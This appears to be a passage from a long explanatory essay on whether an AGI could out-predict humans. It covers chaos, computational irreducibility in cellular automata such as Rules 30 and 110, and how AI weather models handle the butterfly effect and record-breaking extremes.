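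Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. In multistable chaos, the long-run statistics depend on where the system starts. For example, a pinball table might have two separate chambers, one crowded with disks and one nearly empty. The ball bounces chaotically in either, but the number of bounces per minute depends on which chamber it enters, and a tiny difference in the launch may determine that. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as they would if a chaotic motor kept moving the disks. Some patterns may remain even then, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed, but they deny that it could recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

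The horizon formula is also only a rough guide. Boffetta and colleagues call it "too naive to be of actual relevance" in any realistic system. One reason is that λ is an average, and errors grow faster at some times than at others. With one setting of the Lorenz model, the useful forecasting time averaged 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of 1.8, while with another it averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4. In the second case some forecasts last several times as long as others, so an agent that could recognise in advance when errors will grow slowly would know when to trust its forecasts.

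Another reason is that a single exponent can't describe a system whose parts behave very differently. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of two planets and a small asteroid. The asteroid moves chaotically and pulls very slightly on the planets, so all three belong to one chaotic system with one leading exponent. Taken literally, the formula gives the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid, which is clearly wrong. Once a forecaster loses track of the asteroid, its pull acts on the planets like faint random noise. In a simple model with the same structure, the error in the regular part then grows only with the square root of time, and making the pull ten times weaker makes the horizon a hundred times longer. The atmosphere also combines fast small-scale motion with slower large-scale motion, but its errors grow in a more complicated way.

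### Would an AGI be sharper in "linear domains"?

Some people who expect an AGI to share human uncertainty about complex systems make an exception for linear ones. Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, observes that the traditional scientific method works well for bridges, cars and computers because they have few relevant variables, which don't affect each other much. He contrasts them with systems such as road traffic, where he thinks nobody can predict a vehicle's position much more than two minutes ahead.

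A system's predictability depends on whether it damps or amplifies errors, not on whether it is linear. Both linear and nonlinear systems can do either.

For small leans, a broom balanced upright on its handle is an unstable linear system. The force tipping it over is proportional to how far it leans, so any lean grows exponentially. For a uniform stick 1.2 m long, an error in the measured lean grows tenfold about every two thirds of a second. Measuring the lean ten times as precisely therefore gives about two thirds of a second more warning, so warning time grows with the logarithm of precision, as it does in chaotic systems. The tent map illustrates a similar point, since its rule consists of two straight lines and is nonlinear only at the corner where they meet.

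A computer's memory cell is a stable nonlinear system. It stores a 0 or a 1 as a low or high voltage, and if the voltage drifts a little, the circuit pushes it back. Boffetta and colleagues analyse an equation of this kind, which is like that of a ball moving through syrup in a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0. Without random pushes, a ball at position x has velocity x − x³. Balls that start at 0.5 and 0.6 both roll toward 1, and after 3 units of time the gap between them has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.0015. Small errors grow only near the top of the ridge, where they can decide which valley the ball ends up in.

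The ball usually stays in its valley for a very long time under weak random pushes. The typical time before it crosses the ridge grows roughly as e^(h/σ), where h is the ridge's height and σ is the strength of the noise. If h is 10 times σ, this factor is about 22,000. Halving the noise raises it to about 490 million. In a chaotic system, halving the error lengthens the forecast by only (ln 2)/λ.

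The claim about linear domains is therefore more accurate if "stable" replaces "linear". In stable systems, better measurement and better knowledge of the rules translate fully into better predictions. An AGI's advantage over people could still be small, because engineers with ordinary computers already predict many of these systems, such as the cooling of a hot drink, about as well as anyone needs.

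### Weighted sums against expert judgement

The claim could also be about subjects in which the outcome is roughly a weighted sum of several factors. For example, a student's future grades might depend partly on test scores and partly on earlier grades. Such problems have little to do with how errors grow over time. Psychologists have used them to compare people's predictions with those of formulas since the 1950s.

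The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of formulas and trained professionals in 1954 and found that the formulas generally predicted better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas didn't even need good weights. Dawes's simplest method put all the factors on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The regression column uses weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on another.

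| What was predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

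Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor's effect. On average, these weights did as well as the human judges in the ellipse case and better than them in the other four.

Equal weights beat regression except with the psychiatric patients, and the amount of data helps explain why. That study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per weight. The study of first-year grades had 90 students and 10 factors, or 9 students per weight. Dawes estimates that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per factor to beat equal weights, which is an instance of the bias-variance trade-off.

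A weighted sum can predict well even when the true relationship isn't a sum. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, shape and greyness. A plain sum of the three still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because increasing any factor always increased the value. Dawes argues that weighted sums do well wherever each factor pushes the outcome in one direction, whatever the other factors are. Many nonlinear problems meet this condition.

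Dawes's most memorable formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. Only two of 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises anyone repeating the study to ask about happiness before counting, because one woman decided to divorce after seeing her totals. The order of these steps may explain why a later study that asked about happiness after counting found a correlation of 0.81, when an earlier one had found 0.40.

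Larger reviews confirm the pattern, though the typical advantage of formulas is modest. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies and concluded that the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

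An AGI could easily avoid one weakness these studies reveal, which is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. Dawes reports that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, but a spreadsheet can apply such a formula just as consistently as an AGI. In one study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, while ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time. An AGI could therefore beat the loan officers at this task and still do no better than that ratio.

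The formulas themselves leave most of the variation unexplained. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so even the 0.60 for first-year grades leaves 64% unexplained. A dean once dismissed Dawes's results because a correlation of 0.4 was only twice the admissions committee's 0.2, and "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that 16% of the variation is better than 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the other 84% was predictable. He argued that chance affects careers and that early success leads to more success, as when a student who just passes the threshold for a famous department gets better colleagues there and pulls further ahead. A small difference at the start becomes a large one later, which is a social version of error growth.

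His argument makes a low ceiling plausible but doesn't measure it. The comparisons gave people and formulas the same few factors, so they can't show how well an agent with better information would do. Dawes thinks choosing and coding those factors is the part of the job people do well. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, the doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with survival time, but a formula combining the features the same doctors had noted in the biopsies did predict it. An AGI that noticed features the doctors had overlooked could do better than both the doctors and the formula, but these studies don't show by how much.

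## Processes that cannot be computed faster than they happen

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. But even an agent that knew the starting state and the rules exactly might still be uncertain about the outcome, because working it out could take as many steps as the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this property computational irreducibility, meaning that nobody can find the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process takes.

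Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change colour together, step by step, each according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. The simplest kind has a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white as the next colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these elementary rules.

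### A few rows of Rule 30

Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is white will be black at the next step if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell will be black at the next step only if it and its right neighbour are both white.

Suppose the first row has one black cell, written as 1, and every other cell is white, written as 0. After one step the cell to its left becomes black, because its left neighbour is white and its right neighbour is black. The original cell stays black, and the cell to its right becomes black because it has a black left neighbour and is otherwise surrounded by white. At the next step the middle cell has a black left neighbour and is itself black, so it turns white. Continuing in this way gives:

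| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

The left edge of the pattern produced by the Rule 30 cellular automaton looks regular, but the middle column looks random as far as anyone has computed it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counts 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in the column's first billion cells.

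Finding the middle cell at step n by running the rule requires computing every earlier cell that could affect it, which takes about n²/2 updates, or 500 billion for step one million.

Any row of Rule 90 can be calculated without running the steps before it. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. A single black cell also grows into an elaborate pattern, but at step 1,024 only two cells are black, 1,024 places to the left and right of the start. The same holds at every power of 2, and similar arithmetic gives any other row directly. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, calls Rule 90 reducible and Rule 30 "almost certainly" irreducible.

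### A stricter definition

People often call a process irreducible if reaching its nth state requires going through all the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this definition is too strict. A program might go through a slightly altered version of every state and then correct the last one. It would have found no shortcut, even though it never visited the true earlier states.

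Under their definition, an automaton is irreducible if every program that finds its nth state, for every n, either simulates the automaton or approximates the simulation. A program approximates the simulation if it produces one intermediate result for each earlier state, in order, and a second program can recover the true state from each result in far less time than a typical step of the simulation takes.

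They then prove that no program can find the states of an irreducible automaton substantially faster than the best simulation. Their proof converts any program that finds these states into an ordinary step-by-step simulation, by pausing it at each intermediate result to recover the true state. The pauses add almost nothing to the total time. Since the resulting simulation can't beat the best one, the original program can't have been much faster than the best one.

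"Substantially" here means by more than a constant factor as n grows, so a computer a million times faster doesn't count as a shortcut. The definition includes "for every n" because a program could print a stored answer for any single n.

### How this differs from chaos

An agent that knows the exact starting number of the tent map can calculate any later value without going through the steps, even though the map is chaotic and errors double at every step. The value after n steps is the distance from 2ⁿ times the starting number to the nearest even whole number. For example, if the starting number is 0.201, then 2⁹ × 0.201 = 102.912, which is 0.912 away from 102, so the value after nine steps is 0.912.

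With Rule 30, the agent knows the starting row exactly, because it has only one black cell. The agent is uncertain about the middle cell many rows down only because it hasn't computed it, as with a distant digit of pi.

### Rule 110 and the halting problem

Rule 110 is as simple as Rule 30. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

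Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result also limits predictions of what an AI system will ever do. Because Rule 110 can simulate any program, no procedure can determine, for every starting row, whether a given event will ever happen.

Writers often conflate irreducibility with the halting problem, which concerns questions without a time limit. Irreducibility concerns the state at a definite step, which anyone can find by running the rule for long enough. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call Rule 110 the only elementary rule proven irreducible, on the grounds that it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye use a stricter definition and count Rule 110 among the unproven cases.

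Zwirn and Delahaye show that no method can greatly speed up every computation on a universal computer. Some problems take about n² steps to solve and provably can't be solved in many fewer, and such a method would have to speed these up too. But a particular program may still have a shortcut. If a universal computer is running Rule 90, an observer who recognises the rule can compute later states without working through every step in between.

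### What mathematicians have proved

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column of Rule 30: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells appear equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of computation.

The middle column of Rule 30 doesn't start repeating within the first billion steps, but this doesn't prove that it never will. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for 251 steps and then appears to stay one colour for good. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become repetitive, but her proof doesn't rule out that one column does.

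*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, a September preprint (Condrey, 2026), offers a proof that no column can settle on a single colour if the starting row has finitely many black cells. If those cells all lie within w places of the middle, the middle cell can keep its first colour for at most w + 2 rows. Condrey says the first prize question remains open because the middle column could still settle into a longer cycle.

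On the second question, mathematicians can prove that black and white are equally likely when the starting row is random. The middle cell at step t depends on the starting cells up to t places away, and flipping the leftmost of these always flips the middle cell's color. Exactly half of the possible starting rows therefore make the middle cell black at that step. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026), which states this result for a wider class of rules, notes that it implies nothing about the row that starts with a single black cell.

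The third question is the closest to irreducibility, and the known results are weak. One possible shortcut is a small machine that reads the binary digits of n and outputs the nth cell. Such machines exist for some sequences that never repeat. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that such a machine for Rule 30, reading the digits from right to left, would need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out only small machines, and according to the paper, its methods answer none of the three prize questions. Even a proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n steps would not rule out a large shortcut, because at step one million, n steps would be 500,000 times less work than n²/2.

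### Why it is hard to prove for anything in nature

A proof of irreducibility has to exclude every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit of pi required finding all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to calculate a distant binary digit without them, although Wolfram notes that this method still takes at least about n steps.

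Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove any specific process irreducible, and leave this as an open problem. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. But the powers of 2 have a shortcut that is easy to overlook. Getting from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴ takes 1,023 doublings but only ten squarings. With fast multiplication algorithms, the squarings take far less time than the doublings for large powers. The powers of 2 are therefore reducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem.

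Nobody has an exact rule for a forest or an economy, so a proof that no faster computation exists would apply to a model and might not hold for the system itself. It is also unclear what counts as one step of a storm, or how to compare the storm's steps with a computer's.

Sornette and Osorio write in *Prediction* (2010) that mathematicians have proved most dynamical systems irreducible. But the results they rely on concern incompressibility, which is a different property. A sequence is incompressible if no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it, and most sequences are incompressible. Rule 30 has a very short description, so the difficulty in predicting it is the time it takes to run. A result about systems picked at random from all possible systems also establishes little about those that follow simple physical laws.

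The claim that many natural processes are irreducible is a conjecture. It is plausible because people have long looked for shortcuts in many systems without finding them, but their failure is weaker evidence about what an AGI could find.

### Full cost or an approximation

If a process is irreducible, an AGI that wants its exact outcome has to simulate every step, as a person would. Grigoryan's remark that AGI agents face such processes the same way humans do is right in this sense. But an AGI and a person can still have very different amounts of uncertainty. In a year, a person who updated one cell of Rule 30 every second, without sleeping, could work out the middle cell's value up to about step 7,900. A computer making a trillion updates a second would reach about step 8 billion in the same time.

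A computer that is a trillion times faster gets only a million times further, because the work grows with the square of the number of steps. This is still a much bigger improvement than in a chaotic system, where making the starting error a trillion times smaller only adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast.

A forecast of a real process also has to arrive before the event. If simulating one day of a process takes two days, the results always come too late to be forecasts. A computer 20 times faster can simulate ten days in one, so its forecast for the tenth day arrives nine days early. Faster hardware therefore helps with exact prediction only once the simulation runs faster than the process. If the process is a program running on the fastest chips available, a predictor with the same chips can't compute the result sooner without a shortcut.

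The alternative to simulating every step is to accept an approximation. Weather models, for example, treat the air in large blocks instead of following its molecules. Irreducibility concerns exact outcomes, which people rarely need.

### Predicting the large scale exactly

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tested how often one can drop the fine detail of an automaton and still predict what remains. One example is Rule 184, a crude model of one-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is free. They divided the road into pairs of cells and recorded only the number of cars in each pair, not their positions. They found a rule with three colours that predicts these records exactly, two steps at a time.

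The general method divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each possible block a colour. The colouring is accepted only if running the original rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks gives the same result as colouring the blocks first and then running some new rule for one step. The results must match exactly for every possible starting row.

They found acceptable colourings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including many that produce complex patterns. In Rule 146, which looks random, a cell's next colour is black if all three cells are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row at the step before, so large black regions lose one cell from each end at every step, however irregular the pattern around them is. If the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block is coloured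 black only when all its cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, in which a cell's next colour is black only when it and both neighbours are black. Changing one cell of the starting row can cause changes that spread through the fine pattern of Rule 146 without altering the colour of any block.

This improves predictability only to a limited extent. From a random starting row, a given block of three cells is black after ten steps only if 23 particular cells were all black at the start, a chance of about one in 8 million. The coarse rule therefore correctly predicts white almost everywhere but does not describe the irregular pattern that fills the row.

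The result for Rule 110 is even less useful to a forecaster. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. Colouring that pattern black and every other five-cell block white gives a coarse version that turns entirely white after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial. They also found a less drastic version using blocks of 12 cells, in which they could merge patterns and eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns without losing anything that affects later behaviour, but the result was as complex as before.

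Rule 30 is among the 16 rules for which they found no acceptable colouring. They suspected that they lacked computing power, and argued from experiments with random rules that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. Much of that evidence comes from patterns that a rule never produces, as with 01010. Rule 30 has no such patterns, because one can construct a previous row for any row by working from right to left and setting each left neighbour to give the desired colour. Any coarse version of Rule 30 would therefore have to be more informative than those that rely on such patterns.

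The test is also strict because it requires perfect agreement. A forecaster might be satisfied with a description that is nearly always right, or with statistics. For example, anyone can predict that about half of the next million middle cells of Rule 30 will be black, although nobody has proved it.

### Protein structures

Protein folding often appears in lists of processes thought to be irreducible. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to try one by one. Simulating the physics is also slow, because each step typically covers only about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A protein that folds in a millisecond therefore needs about 500 billion steps, which would take about 16 years at 1,000 steps a second.

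AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without simulating the folding. It learned from more than 100,000 experimentally determined structures, and it compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these comparisons contain clues about which parts end up close together. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted about two thirds of the structures almost as accurately as experiments do.

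AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms in a folded protein, but not the order in which the parts come together, the shapes the chain passes through or how long folding takes. Those may be as hard to predict as ever. The finished structure is easier to predict partly because many different folding paths lead to it, much as balls released at different points roll into the same valley.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that an important question about a process can take little computation to answer even when the process takes a great deal to simulate. It doesn't refute the conjecture that the folding path is irreducible. The shortcut depended on a large number of proteins whose structures were already known, and an AGI forecasting financial crises would not have that many examples.

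### The same process, an easier question

Whether a process is irreducible depends on the question asked about it and the level of detail required, and even Rule 30 has some easy questions. Counting from the left edge of the pattern, the first two cells are black and the third is white at every step from the second onward. The fourth cell's next colour depends on the current second, third and fourth cells. Since the second is black and the third is white, the fourth changes colour at every step. It is white at even steps, so it will be white at step one trillion. Finding the middle cell of the same row by running the rule would take about 16,000 years at a trillion cell updates a second.

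A more capable agent could find easy questions and useful levels of description that people have missed. Better methods have already done this on a small scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for colourings that turn one elementary rule into another by trying every possibility, which limited them to blocks of four cells. Blocks of seven have about 3 × 10³⁸ colourings, too many to try one by one. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built up each colouring one pattern at a time and abandoned it at the first contradiction. Their method needed about 200 times fewer comparisons for blocks of four, and they could search all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They found 56 new pairs of rules in which one is a coarse version of the other.

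Song and Grochow found all the new pairs at blocks of five or six cells, and none at seven. They also found no coarse version of any of the 16 resistant rules, and they leave open whether one exists. An AGI could search much larger blocks, and might find a coarse version of Rule 30 or prove that there is none.

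## Weather prediction: how AI models meet the limits of chaos

The weather is chaotic, but forecasters know the physics well, measure the atmosphere every day and find out within days whether each forecast was right. AI models now forecast about as well as the best conventional ones, so the weather provides unusually direct evidence of what a new kind of forecaster can do about chaos.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

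Meteorologists usually say that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

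If errors always doubled every five days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by five days, and two weeks would have been the limit only for the instruments of 1966. In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason why better measurements can't keep extending forecasts indefinitely. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones change faster. An error in the small motions soon ruins the forecast of those motions, then spreads to larger ones. Measuring finer detail delays the spread of errors to the large weather systems, but each extra level of detail adds less delay than the one before.

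In the standard theory of turbulence, the time that errors take to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that errors take 5 days to spread from features 2,000 km across to features 4,000 km across. They then take 3.1 days to spread from 1,000 km to 2,000 km, 2.0 days from 500 km to 1,000 km, and so on. Even errors that begin in infinitely small features reach the largest ones after

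5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

| Size of the features where the errors begin | Days until they reach 4,000 km features |
|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 5.0 |
| 1,000 km | 8.1 |
| 500 km | 10.1 |
| 250 km | 11.4 |
| 1 km | 13.5 |

In this example, removing every error in features larger than 1 km gives a forecast of 13.5 days, and removing the smaller errors too would add little more than an hour. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though many people use the term for the ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions that even the tent map has.

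*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how the butterfly effect unfolds in detailed physical simulations. Tiny errors grow first in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match between simulations. The differences then spread outward in waves, and after about two weeks they have changed even the largest weather patterns. Selz and Craig ran one simulation on a 2.5 km grid with starting differences 1,000 times smaller than today's typical errors. The squared difference in wind grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, whereas errors of today's size take about a day to double.

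The two-week limit is a rough figure. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. According to Vonich and Hakim, more complete simulations give about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. The limit also depends on the kind of forecast. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure refers to large-scale pressure patterns several kilometres up. Rain from local storm systems can be predicted only one or two days ahead, and a tropical cyclone's strength, once it has reached its peak, can be predicted one to three days ahead.

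Forecasters haven't reached the two-week limit because the errors in their starting conditions are still too large. Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

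### How AI models learn the weather

To make a conventional forecast, a computer combines measurements from satellites, balloons and weather stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It then solves the equations for air, heat and moisture in short time steps, using simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds.

An AI weather model replaces most or all of the equations with a neural network. Developers usually train the network on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state at a later time, typically 6 to 24 hours ahead. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so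 a ten-day forecast in 6-hour steps requires running the network 40 times.

Early models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather are trained to produce a single forecast with the smallest average error, which makes the forecast too smooth. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error shows a half-strength storm over both. Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible futures. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, and repeated runs with different noise produce the ensemble. Conventional forecasters also make ensembles, by running their model from slightly different starting states.

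*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have outperformed the best physics-based models on standard scores for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and that once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have also begun to rival physics-based models at about a month ahead, where forecasters predict probabilities instead of each day's weather.

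AI forecasts still depend on physical models. ECMWF used a physical model to produce ERA5, and most AI forecasts start from a state that a physical model helped to estimate. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physical modelling deteriorated, AI forecasts would too.

### Record-breaking weather

A model that learns from past weather might fail when something unprecedented happens. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi did worse than ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast in conditions that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much.

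Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too low if researchers look only at days that turned out extreme. Suppose that on Monday, Friday's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees. A perfect forecast of the average is 40. If a study includes Friday only when the temperature breaks a record of 41 degrees, the forecast will always be 2 degrees too low in that study.

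A fairer test uses the probability that a forecast gave to a record, and counts false alarms as well as misses. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran this test on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared two AI ensembles with the raw output of ECMWF's physical ensemble and with the same output after a standard statistical correction.

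The first column below gives a score for the whole range of temperatures in a forecast. For a forecast of a single temperature, this score is the number of degrees by which it was wrong. The second column gives the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all cases. These two columns cover forecasts three days ahead, while the last column covers all the forecast lengths tested.

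| Ensemble | Improvement over ECMWF, all temperatures | Improvement over ECMWF, heat records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

With the statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed fewer records, about as many as the AI models did, but its probabilities for records were still less accurate than theirs.

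Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's and also found that the AI ensembles predicted heat and cold records better, at almost every forecast length and for almost every margin by which the record was broken. Their advantage on wind records shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts. Both ensemble comparisons cover only 2022, so they include few independent heatwaves.

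Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI and physical forecasts contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and that their rankings depend on how heavily a score penalises false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusts all the forecasts statistically before comparing them, and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record levels. For temperature, the reported failure seems to come mostly from comparing different kinds of forecast, so it is weak evidence that AI models can't predict anything outside their training data.

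AI models have a clearer weakness with tropical cyclones. Beucler and colleagues report that the models often predict a cyclone's track well for the first few days but get its strength wrong. ERA5 misrepresents cyclone strength in a similar way, so training on more of it wouldn't help. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, a small extra model estimated the storm's strength from the surrounding conditions in the AI forecast and recovered much of the missing accuracy. The forecast therefore contained useful information about the storm's strength even though its own figure was wrong.

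### AI models without a butterfly effect

If AI models have learned how the atmosphere behaves, tiny errors should grow in them as they do in detailed physical simulations. Selz and Craig tested this in six AI models by running five forecasts with each, starting from 26 June 2021, when strong storms hit North America. The starting conditions of the five forecasts differed by a thousandth of the size of typical errors.

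In the Pangu-Weather and Aurora models, the differences grew no faster than large errors do. GraphCast and GenCast showed some faster growth, but it was scattered evenly around the globe instead of occurring where it was raining. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed fast growth on graphics chips but not on ordinary processors. Because this growth depended on the chip, Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise. After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models, AI and physical.

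If a model without the butterfly effect were right, each tenfold improvement in measurements would extend forecasts by the same amount, without limit. Selz and Craig regard the missing butterfly effect as a fault of the models. It does little harm for now because errors in the starting conditions are still too large for the effect to matter much.

Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in four newer ensemble models, starting from the same date. In all four, the largest differences moved from smaller to larger features over time, as they should. They also conclude that the models don't reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well, but the evidence for this is weaker. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with as much variation as ECMWF's ensemble. That variation was already at its maximum, so it couldn't grow rapidly. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began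 with much less variation, which didn't grow as expected.

### Forecasting better with less detail

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models forecast so well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. They first trained one network to predict tomorrow's weather from today's, and another with the same design to predict yesterday's. They then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of departure from normal weather. Meteorologists usually consider a forecast useful if this correlation is above 0.6. It stayed above that level for 9.1 days in the forecasts and 6.5 days in the backward predictions.

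Predicting the atmosphere's past from its present should be nearly impossible, for the same reason that it is hard to tell how hot a lukewarm cup of tea used to be. An error in the tea's temperature shrinks as the tea cools, so it grows when the calculation runs backward. In the atmosphere, friction and mixing smooth out the smallest motions fastest, so errors in those motions grow fastest in a backward calculation. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran ordinary physical equations backward, the results quickly became absurd.

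They attribute both the backward predictions and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining in the training data. ERA5 leaves out small features, and models that predict 6 or 24 hours at a time skip the fast changes in between. A network trained on such data learns a smoother version of the atmosphere, in which errors grow more slowly.

They tested this explanation on a simple system called Lorenz 96, which has 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale weather. They trained 12 networks with the same design, six to predict forward in time and six to predict backward. Half learned from the slow variables alone and half from all the variables. The networks used time steps of 1, 5 or 10 units.

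The network trained on the most complete data, all 264 variables at the shortest time step, behaved most like the real system. Small errors grew rapidly in it, and backward prediction failed. But its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of forecasts from the network trained only on those variables at the longest time step. In that second network, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

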